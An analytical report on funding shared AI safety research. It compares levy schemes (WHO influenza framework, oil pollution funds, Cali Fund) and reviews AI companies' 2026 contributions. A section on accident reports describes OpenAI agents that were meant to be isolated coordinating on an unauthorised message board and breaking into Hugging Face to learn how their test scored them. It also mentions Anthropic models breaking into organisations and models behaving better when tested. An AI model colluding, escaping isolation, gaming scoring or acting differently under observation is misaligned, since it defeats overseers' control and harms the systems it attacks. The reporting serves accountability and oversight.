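Laboratories in a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO) collect and analyse influenza viruses from around the world. Manufacturers use the samples and data to make vaccines, medicines and tests. In 2011 governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which these manufacturers help pay for pandemic preparation. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* puts their combined payment at $28 million a year. The Framework set the amount at half of the network's running costs in 2010.

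A company owes a payment if it makes influenza products and has used the network. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution Questionnaire 2026* (2026) defines use broadly, to include receiving viruses and reagents, laboratory services, and information such as genetic sequences or reports from the meetings that choose vaccine strains. The definition covers the past 15 years, so a company that stops using the network shortly before payment is due still owes. WHO finds contributors through a yearly questionnaire, which it also sends to everyone in its database of virus shipments, so it doesn't rely entirely on companies coming forward.

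This arrangement applies the principle of fair play, since a manufacturer that uses the network is like Jones, who drew water from his neighbours' well. The WHO considers each company's nature and capacities when it divides the total, so large and small manufacturers pay different amounts.

The Framework is a resolution, not a treaty, so it doesn't itself bind companies. The WHO has leverage because manufacturers need the viruses, and it signs binding contracts with those that receive them. In these contracts, the recipients usually promise to supply products in a pandemic. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, more than 100 such contracts have secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral medicine and 250,000 diagnostic kits. The cash payments have reached $350 million and supported 86 countries.

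That total equals twelve and a half years of full payments, which is a good record for a scheme without legal force, though a fixed sum loses value as prices rise. A bigger weakness is that the Framework covers only influenza. Governments have since agreed a broader pandemic treaty, but manufacturers' obligations under it were still to be negotiated in January 2026, according to Global Health Centre's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026), and by July the talks needed an extension. The drug industry's federation, IFPMA, complained in its *Statement on PABS Instrument* (2026) that countries were moving from open sharing of pathogen data towards restricted use, which it said could slow research. The industry has an interest in free data, but the danger is real, because putting a price on data gives the people who hold them a reason to restrict access.

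### Oil: paying by the tonne

When a tanker spills oil, its owner and insurer pay for the damage up to a limit. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds cover further losses, up to about $1 billion. Companies and other bodies that receive oil by sea finance the Funds through levies that governments set. The main body, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member states.

The rule is very simple, as IOPC Funds (2025) explain. Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil in a member state in a year must contribute. The governing body decides how much money it needs, divides this by the tonnes that all members' receivers took in, and charges everyone the same rate per tonne. In November 2025 it set a general levy of £8 million. Receivers had taken in about 1.445 billion tonnes in 2024, so the rate was

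£8,000,000 / 1,445,223,684 ≈ £0.0055 per tonne.

The governing body levied another £26.5 million for three large spills. For a large spill, the Fund charges companies according to the oil they received in the year before the accident, so they cannot reduce their share afterwards. A company that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years would owe about £236,000 in total on oil worth billions of pounds a year.

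Governments must report the tonnages, and the Fund then invoices the companies directly, which are required to pay. According to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), 98% of contributions have been paid, and compensation since 1978 totals £823 million. After the *Princess Empress* sank off the Philippines in 2023, nearly 37,000 claims received a payment, most of them in the fishing industry. The Fund also returns money it does not need, including £51.2 million of the £118 million it raised for the *Erika* spill of 1999.

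The scheme's main weakness is missing reports. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had not reported all their tonnages, and the Dominican Republic's were missing as far back as 1999. Since 2016, the Fund has delayed compensation for a government's own costs if it has two years of missing reports or unpaid contributions, until it corrects the problem. Sixteen states were in that position, though their fishermen could still be paid. Since 2023, the Fund has also been able to bill companies based on estimates. The United States has never joined the 1992 Fund. Uninsured ships, some of them in the "dark fleet" that evades sanctions, are adding to the risk.

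Oil receivers pay the same rate whether they hire safe ships or dangerous ones, so the levy gives them little reason to choose carefully. It is also unclear why receivers should pay instead of shipowners, who have more control over the risk. The two groups share the cost under voluntary agreements. According to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*, they must correct the balance if a review finds that either side has paid more than 60% of the cost of claims.

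Even a simple formula sometimes needs adjusting for political reasons. The Supplementary Fund, which provides extra cover for 34 states, first charged its members in 2006. Japan had received almost 32% of the oil, but a temporary rule capped its share of the bill at 20%, and companies elsewhere paid the rest. In the AI example, a similar cap of 40% would cut A's bill under the revenue rule from 600 to 400, and B and C would have to pay another 200 between them.

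### The Cali Fund: paying if you wish

Drug companies, plant breeders and others develop products from the genetic sequences of wild plants, animals and microbes, which they can download free from public databases. In 2024 governments created the Cali Fund so that companies profiting from these data would help protect the places and communities the data came from. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (Makowska-Curran, 2026) sets out the terms. The Fund covers seven sectors, one of which includes AI. A company should pay if its three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested payment is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue.

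Makowska-Curran's model takes the lower of the two. A company with a profit margin above 10% would pay on its revenue, and one with a lower margin would pay on its profit. A loss-making company would pay nothing, however large its sales.

Makowska-Curran estimates that the Fund would raise $3.6 billion a year if all 21,690 eligible companies paid, and $929 million with realistic voluntary participation. By the end of 2025 it had received $1,000, from a small British company called TierraViva AI, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026). By 10 November 2026, five small companies had paid a total of $10,588, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). That is about 0.001% of the $929 million she considered realistic for a single year.

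No large drug company had paid. The 15 biggest would have owed about $756 million on their 2025 results, according to a calculation cited in UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*. Companies say they are holding back because they want to know how the Fund will spend the money and worry about paying twice if a country does not recognise the Fund's certificates. The industry's federation adds that not every medicine depends on genetic data. Juliette Landry of the think tank IDDRI says in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not.

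At a UN summit in Armenia in October 2026, governments confirmed the recommended rates but put off other rules until 2028, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*. Payment remains voluntary. Some of the companies' objections are reasonable, and better rules might bring in some money, but companies would still benefit from letting others pay.

### Why two schemes collect money and one does not

| | Influenza framework | Oil funds | Cali Fund |
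|---|---|---|---|
| Who should pay | Influenza manufacturers that have used the WHO's network in the past 15 years | Anyone receiving over 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year | Larger companies in seven sectors that use genetic sequence data |
| Formula | A fixed total, divided with regard to each company's nature and capacities | A total set each year, divided by tonnes received | A fixed rate of 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue |
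| Is payment compulsory? | Not by law, but manufacturers need the viruses and sign contracts for them | Yes, in states that have joined | No |
| Money collected or paid out | $350 million collected in 15 years | £823 million paid in compensation since 1978 | $10,588 collected by November 2026 |
| Main weakness | Covers only influenza | Missing reports, and some large countries outside | Almost nobody pays |

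The law requires contributions to the oil funds, and the WHO supplies something that manufacturers cannot easily get elsewhere. The Cali Fund has neither advantage, because anyone can download the data without paying.

Published safety research is much more like genetic data than virus samples. A developer can read a paper on detecting deception in models without telling anyone, so a levy on using such research would be hard to collect. It would also discourage companies from using the research. Withholding safety warnings from developers that had not paid would be even worse, because it would put the public at risk too. A compulsory levy on something measurable, such as sales or the computing power used for training, therefore looks more promising.

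Makowska-Curran's estimates give another reason to doubt that AI companies would pay voluntarily. She estimates that information and AI companies would provide about 25% of the Cali Fund's income if everyone paid, but 11% under realistic voluntary participation. The drug industry's share would rise from 26% to almost 50%. These estimates rest on assumptions about how willing companies are to pay, not on observations, and they leave out American companies because the United States is not a party to the biodiversity convention.

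Low rates probably also help the oil funds. In the AI example, $1,000 million is 1% of the three companies' combined revenue, far more than oil receivers pay as a share of what their oil is worth. AI companies would therefore have more reason than oil receivers to fight the levy in court or move to avoid it.

### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. A developer that signed it would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. The rate would rise in brackets, as income tax does in many countries, with each bracket set as a percentage of the world's economic output. O'Keefe and colleagues left the final numbers open. With brackets like those in their illustration, a company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50%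 on anything above that.

Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, slightly less than it does now, and one company makes a profit of $2 trillion.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $900 billion | 1% | $9 billion |
| Last $1,000 billion | 20% | $200 billion |
| Total: $2,000 billion | | $209 billion |

The company would give away about 10% of its profit. A company with a profit of $150 billion would pay $0.5 billion, and one with a profit of $90 billion would pay nothing.

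Because the threshold is so high, a developer that expects to make ordinary profits gives up almost nothing by signing the clause, and its shareholders have little reason to object to a payment that is due only if they have become very rich. O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted the promise to be enforceable as a contract, so that a company could not drop it once the money arrived.

The clause is based on the view that those who gain most owe most, and its main purpose is to spread the benefits of AI. It would be a poor way to fund shared safety. Companies A, B and C would contribute nothing, because even B's profit of $8 billion is far below the threshold. Safety research is also most useful before a company builds a system powerful enough to earn $2 trillion, and under the clause the company would pay only afterwards. A company could try to borrow against its future windfall, but few lenders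 would agree because the windfall may never come.

### Taxing AI

An AI tax could start straight away. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* for a tax that would make the public a part-owner of AI. The argument from the global tree of knowledge could also support this, because the public helped to create what the models learned from. Ownership would give the public an income as AI companies grew, and possibly shareholder votes. But a government that owned shares in a developer would lose money when it delayed that developer's next model, so it might be more reluctant to regulate.

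Others would tax tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes and for which companies usually charge customers. In 2025, Dario Amodei suggested a version of this tax, in which perhaps 3% of the revenue from using AI models would go to the government to redistribute, because he feared that AI would take many people's jobs. A 3% tax on the sales of A, B and C would raise $3 billion a year. Amodei's suggestion didn't reserve any of the money for safety, but a third of it would pay for the whole safety budget if legislators set it aside for that purpose.

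| Proposal | What triggers payment | Main use of the money | Provision for shared safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Extraordinary profit | Spreading AI's benefits widely | None unless the recipients choose it, and probably too late |
| Polcz and Bearer-Friend's AI tax | A tax set by law | Making the public a co-owner of AI | None in the aim itself |
| Token tax | Sales of AI use | Income for people who lose out | None unless legislators set some aside |
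| Trout's fee, described earlier | Estimated risk of a large training run | Safety research | All or most of it |

A token tax also has gaps. A fixed charge per token would cost a company the same whether its model translated a menu or helped someone break into a power station. If the tax covered only sales, it would miss models that a company uses internally, including any that it uses to build the next model. It would also miss open models that people run on their own computers, because nobody would count the tokens. These gaps are serious if the tax is meant to make companies pay for risk, but they matter little if it is meant to support incomes.

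Supporters of safety could seek part of the revenue from a general AI tax, but they would compete with voters who want that money paid out in cash. A separate levy for shared safety could be much smaller, and legislators could defend it as a charge for a service the industry needs. But a fund with guaranteed income may keep spending after the need has passed.

### Contributions in kind

Suppose company A owes $600 million under the revenue rule and offers computing power in place of part of it. The computing power has a list price of $200 million but costs A only $80 million to provide, since some of its chips would otherwise stand idle. The researchers who would receive it are short of staff, not chips, and would have paid $50 million for it.

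The fund should credit A with $50 million. If it credits the list price, it loses $200 million in cash and gets something it would have paid only $50 million for, so the shared budget is $150 million worse off. With a $50 million credit, A would do better to pay cash, and it should. If the researchers had needed the chips enough to pay $120 million, both A and the fund would gain from A providing them. The same test works for seconded staff.

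It works badly for access to unreleased models, which nobody sells. The influenza framework suggests a better approach. The WHO's contracts specify a share of production or a number of doses, and don't deduct the value of those vaccines from the manufacturer's cash contribution. A developer could similarly owe outside testers a certain number of weeks with each new model, in addition to its money. Incident reports should also be a separate duty. A company shouldn't be able to pay instead of warning others, and it shouldn't owe less money because it warned them.

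The fund would need to be more careful in crediting research, because a company can label ordinary product work as safety research. The fund could credit only projects that its own reviewers had chosen beforehand and whose results the company agreed to publish. That would exclude some good work that researchers started on their own, but companies would still have their usual reasons to do it.

Restraint is the hardest contribution to value, since a company could claim billions in lost sales and outsiders could not check the claim. Giving credit for delays would reward the companies with the most ambitious release plans. It is safer to leave restraint out of the formula and treat it as part of the duty not to endanger people.

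### Do ordinary taxes already discharge the duty?

B could fairly say that it already contributes. At the American federal rate of 21%, it would pay $1.68 billion in tax on its profit of $8 billion, more than the whole shared safety budget. Governments can spend that money on AI safety. If they spend it on roads instead, B might say that the fault lies with the voters and not with B.

Milton Friedman would agree. On the other views, the answer depends on what the duty is for. A furniture maker with the same profit pays the same tax as B without exposing anyone to a risk of catastrophe, so the tax cannot be a payment for risk. Paying income tax also doesn't excuse a lorry driver from paying for a wall he knocks down.

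B's reply is stronger against a duty based on gain, since a profit tax already takes more from those who gain more. But most of B's tax goes to one country's government, while both the benefits B draws on and the risks it creates extend across borders. And A, which has twice B's sales, pays no profit tax as long as it spends everything it earns.

Double charging is a fair concern, and governments can avoid it by subtracting from the levy what general taxes already pay for. If they provide 400 of the 1,000 from their ordinary budgets, the levy needs to raise only 600. Under the expected-harm rule, A would then pay 60, B 180 and C 360. One reason for governments to pay a share is that the public also gains from AI safety. The influenza framework also split costs, charging manufacturers half. But this reason weakens as more of the public's gain comes from avoiding harm caused by the companies'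 own models.

### Small developers and open models

Most levies exempt small companies, because collecting a few hundred pounds from each of thousands of firms is not worth the trouble. A firm that has just crossed the oil funds' threshold would owe only about £830 towards the general levy for 2025, so the jump from nothing hardly matters. With a larger charge, it would be better to exempt the first part of every company's revenue, because a firm might otherwise hold back its sales to stay below the threshold.

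Exempting AI companies by size alone would be a mistake. In the example, C is the smallest company but creates 60% of the expected harm. A better rule would exempt companies whose models fall below a threshold of dangerous capability, however much they sell, and charge a small frontier developer at least something for risk. A bill of 600 would take 30% of C's profit, and might bankrupt a new company. Some people would say that a company that cannot pay for its risks should not take them. Legislators who thought this too harsh could cap the payment at a percentage of revenue, as long as the company still had to meet the same safety rules as the others.

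Developers that give their models away are harder to charge. Their revenue may be tiny even if their models are used everywhere, and they cannot recall a model after releasing it. They would owe almost nothing if the charge were based on revenue, but might owe more than they could ever raise if it were based on expected harm. They have also given something to the world, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh include releasing models among the ways advanced technology could benefit everybody. But a free model counts towards shared safety only if it makes AI safer, for instance by letting university researchers study how models work, and that contribution does not cancel a risk created by the same release.

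The oil funds offer a possible solution. They charge the company that receives the oil at the port, which is easy to find, rather than every ship. A government could likewise charge cloud companies that sell the use of open models, in proportion to those sales. This would raise money from the businesses that profit, not from volunteers who post models online. It would miss people who run models on their own machines, and it would not make developers more careful. Developers of powerful open models should therefore have to give testers access before release, even if they owe no money. Universities, public research institutions and public databases owe nothing to the Cali Fund, according to Sakshi Post's *Companies to use data from genetic resources to contribute to biodiversity fund* (2025). That exemption is sensible and could apply here too.

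### Who should hold the money

Money kept in a company's own foundation is a poor substitute for a payment to a common fund, because the company can favour research that helps its products and drop a grant that produces embarrassing results. In all three existing schemes, somebody other than the contributors holds the money. The WHO receives the influenza payments, and independent experts review the projects every two years. Member governments run the oil funds, although the industry pays into them. A UN office holds the Cali Fund's money for a 1% fee, and a separate steering committee decides where it goes.

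Separating the people who hold the money from those who spend it makes theft and favouritism harder. AI developers know a great deal about which research is worth funding, so the fund's managers should ask for their advice. But developers shouldn't vote on grants to the people who test their models.

Governments will probably find it easiest to start with national funds, since they already have tax offices and courts. But a national fund would tend to pay its own country's laboratories and might neglect dangers that mostly threaten people abroad. An international fund could correct this, but countries would have to join it. The oil funds have managed without the United States, but an AI fund without it could not collect from most of the leading developers unless other countries charged those developers for selling in their markets.

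An international fund also needs a formula for spending, which can undo much of what the formula for contributions achieved. Makowska-Curran found that if the Cali Fund shared out its money according to where genetic data came from, a group of mostly rich countries would get 47.8% and African states 6.4%, because wealthy countries have collected and published far more of the data. An AI safety fund would have the same problem if it gave grants only to the strongest research teams, since most of its money would go to a few rich cities. That may be right for basic research, whose results everyone can use, but it would do little for a country that needed engineers to protect its water pumps. The fund should therefore keep a separate budget for such countries and decide its size before applications arrive.

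## What AI companies have contributed, and whether their promises held

Frontier developers have not had to pay a levy for shared safety, so they have decided for themselves what to contribute. They have given little money for their size but have been more generous with access and information, especially since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Money for research

The nearest thing to a common fund is the AI Safety Fund, which supports independent researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and the fund followed that October. The fund has raised more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Part of that money came from three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn, not from the companies.

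The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million. One pays for software that watches AI agents for signs of scheming, and another for a comparison of how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. The fund received over 100 proposals, so it accepted only about one in ten. Some of the others were probably weak, but researchers don't seem to have lacked ideas. The fund had asked for proposals in late 2024, about a year before it announced the grants.

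An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The institute announced in 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund since then. Three of the 11 grant winners, Apollo Research, Faculty and SecureBio, now evaluate models or risk reports for OpenAI or Anthropic. The grants did not necessarily affect their work, but it would be better if the companies' own association did not manage money for the people who check the companies' models.

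The British government's Alignment Project avoids this problem because a public body, the AI Security Institute, runs it. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the first grants went to researchers in eight countries. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the £27 million. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed.

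The OpenAI Foundation has far more to give. At the end of 2025 its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It began that year with only $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million.

In March 2026 Bret Taylor, chair of the OpenAI Foundation, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The Foundation seems to be keeping to that, since by early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

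Much of this money has nothing to do with shared safety. The Foundation's "AI resilience" programme comes closest, and Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reports that in June it was finalising more than $130 million of grants. Even that programme is divided among preventing engineered pandemics, defending computer systems, making models safe, and studying AI's effects on young people. Other grants fund research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. A further $50 million went to 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, art and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

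OpenAI itself has made smaller gifts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the company committed the money in November 2026 to research on AI and children, and that the researchers keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative findings. These terms matter more than the amount because they stop the company from burying an awkward result.

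Much larger promises have yet to be fulfilled. OpenAI's Foundation, Anthropic and Elon Musk could together have almost $300 billion for philanthropy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). But in October neither Anthropic nor the Foundation had published detailed plans for its fund, though Anthropic had suggested that its fund might help workers displaced by AI. If 1% of the $300 billion went to shared safety, that would be 300 times the AI Safety Fund.

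### Computing power and early access

Anthropic's largest contribution in kind is probably Project Glasswing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and could write programs to exploit them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In April 2026, Anthropic let selected companies and maintainers of free software use the model to find and repair flaws first, instead of releasing it to everyone. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure free software.

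The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their list price, but the participants got something they couldn't have bought elsewhere. Critics would say Anthropic was cleaning up after itself, since its own model had created the danger. But other companies' models were likely to find the same flaws soon, and a repaired browser is safer against all of them. The main gap is in who took part. A large software company can use such a model at once, while a small water company abroad must wait for its suppliers to send a repair and then install it.

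OpenAI has opened its models to outside researchers through a Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) says that fellows also receive a stipend and technical support. They can work on topics such as privacy and the oversight of agents. Six months is enough for a focused experiment, but few researchers would leave a university post for a fellowship that short.

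### What companies told others about accidents

The reports on the Hugging Face breach show that AI companies can contribute information nobody else has. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, three days after it ended, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. In late August OpenAI published a technical account, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published independent ones. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them.

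Other developers can use these findings to check whether their own agents have found ways to communicate, and whether their tests reward agents for attacking the scoring system. Outsiders could not have learned this from the finished model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the breach also led to a wave of admissions about similar behaviour. At the end of July, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

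These reports don't show how much the companies still haven't disclosed. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. No court has tested that claim yet, and many of the 80 may have been minor. But as long as companies choose which incidents to describe, the public cannot tell whether a company that reports few incidents has actually had few.

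Charity paid for part of the investigation into OpenAI's accident. Redwood runs on a $36 million philanthropic grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings, so charities that fund scrutiny of these companies will have more to spend if the companies' shares do well.

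### The gifts beside the companies' income

OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with Anthropic's $16.96 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

| Contribution | Amount | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, all donors since 2023 | Over $10 million | Anthropic's revenue in one quarter | About 0.06% |
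| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | OpenAI's revenue in one quarter | About 0.08% |
| Project Glasswing credits, at list price | Up to $100 million | Anthropic's revenue in one quarter | Up to 0.6% |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants, June 2026 | Over $130 million | The Foundation's stake at the end of 2025 | About 0.08% |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes. If it and OpenAI had each given 1% of that quarter's revenue to a common fund, they would have raised about $270 million. The companies could multiply what they have given so far many times over with little effect on their finances, so competition is a poor excuse for giving so little, even for a company in a close race.

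The ratios don't show that the companies neglect safety. They leave out access, incident reports, delayed releases and the pay of the companies' own safety researchers, who publish some of their work. Revenue also has to cover expenses, and OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its sales. The Foundation would have to sell shares before it could give most of its wealth away, and a quick sale could lower the share price.

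A ratio also doesn't measure what the money achieved. A $500,000 grant that produced a reliable test for deception would be worth more than $50 million of computing power given to researchers who had no use for it. Measuring results would require following the projects for years, and most of them began recently.

### The pauses of 2026

Restraint could be worth far more than these gifts. In August and September 2026 both leading companies stopped some of their work.

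| Announced | Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and the riskier environments in which it trains models | Several weeks for the training environments |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident that it had added enough safeguards |
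| Late September, in press reports | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date in the reports |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the September dates come from the Associated Press and Reuters. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during this work.

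OpenAI stopped work more than once while its rivals carried on, which counts against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop alone. But the pauses were short or partial. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing another model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

Each pause also followed trouble at the company that paused, so it resembles a factory that stops poisoning a river. According to Reuters, GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, which would have made it a risky product for customers as well as a danger to the public. Holding back a model that worked well because the world was not ready for it would be a greater contribution. Project Glasswing came closer, since Anthropic limited access to a model that customers would have paid for.

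Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious plan with three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Second, developers would coordinate with one another on the speed of progress. Third, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one a company can take alone. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment.

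A company can still promise to slow down if its rivals do, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, had already found such offers too vague in July. It noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of a pause, provided that several well-funded developers in several countries stopped at the same time and everyone could verify the terms. None had said what danger would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Amodei's essay and the summer's pauses drew more attention to the idea, but there were still no specific terms for rivals to agree to.

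### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, when training had finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is too late. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months, where it could do serious harm. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testers can't see by examining the model alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. No test of a finished model could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because it happened during development.

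Apollo does such work, so it has an interest in this argument. The argument is still sound, and the breach is good evidence for it.

Anthropic acted on its pledge within about a month. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November, when it introduced four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

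| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months, with limited access |
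| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with them. METR still cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Withholding the design is awkward because information that a company wants to hide from rivals may also be relevant to a model's risks. Reuters reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had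 both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

Altman had also promised "employee-like access", and many researchers think OpenAI has fallen short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees. None can read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work. Apollo's team may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would discourage an engineer worried about a cover-up.

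OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme and the choice of partners but concludes that the scheme does not meet Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented it as a way to keep its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, without mentioning the stronger promise Altman made that month.

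Apollo did secure one valuable right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers of its findings can therefore know where it was not able to look. This doesn't replace the missing access, but it prevents OpenAI from presenting a narrow inspection as a full one.

So far, Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI has kept part of its promise with four. Both companies still choose who inspects them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds a harder test: whether the findings influence a company's decisions about what to train or release. That will become clear only when an evaluator reports a problem that would be expensive to fix.

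### How companies scored on earlier promises

The evaluators are too new to show whether such promises last, but the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 have a longer record. Nine more companies joined over the following year. All sixteen promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect their model weights from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content.

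*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme to rate the 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on public evidence that each had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

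The researchers counted only what companies had made public, so the 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. They may also have good reasons not to describe their security. But a promise is of little use to the public if nobody outside the company can tell whether it was kept. Wang and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify.

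The next set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a policy for managing severe risks, and four joined later. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety policy by December 2025, ten months after the February 2025 deadline, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, still had no published policy in the summer of 2026. The institute advised both Z.ai and Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full policy.

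METR also found that all 12 policies described safeguards for releasing models and provided for updating the policy itself. Nine had conditions for halting a release, but only eight had conditions for halting development, the most burdensome promise for the companies. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none for development, although the Seoul commitments covered it too.

METR recorded whether a policy contained a given element but did not assess its quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria from risk management in dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not adopting practices that at least one competitor already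 used, and they could hardly blame that on the science being too young.

### The Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers conduct as well as written policies. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from testing for dangerous capabilities to protecting whistleblowers. One indicator measures companies' support for outside safety research, including funding, mentoring and access to models.

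The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents. They also sent the companies 35 questions, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven independent experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall grade.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (C = 2.0, A = 4.0) | Change since the previous edition |
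|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | None |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Down |
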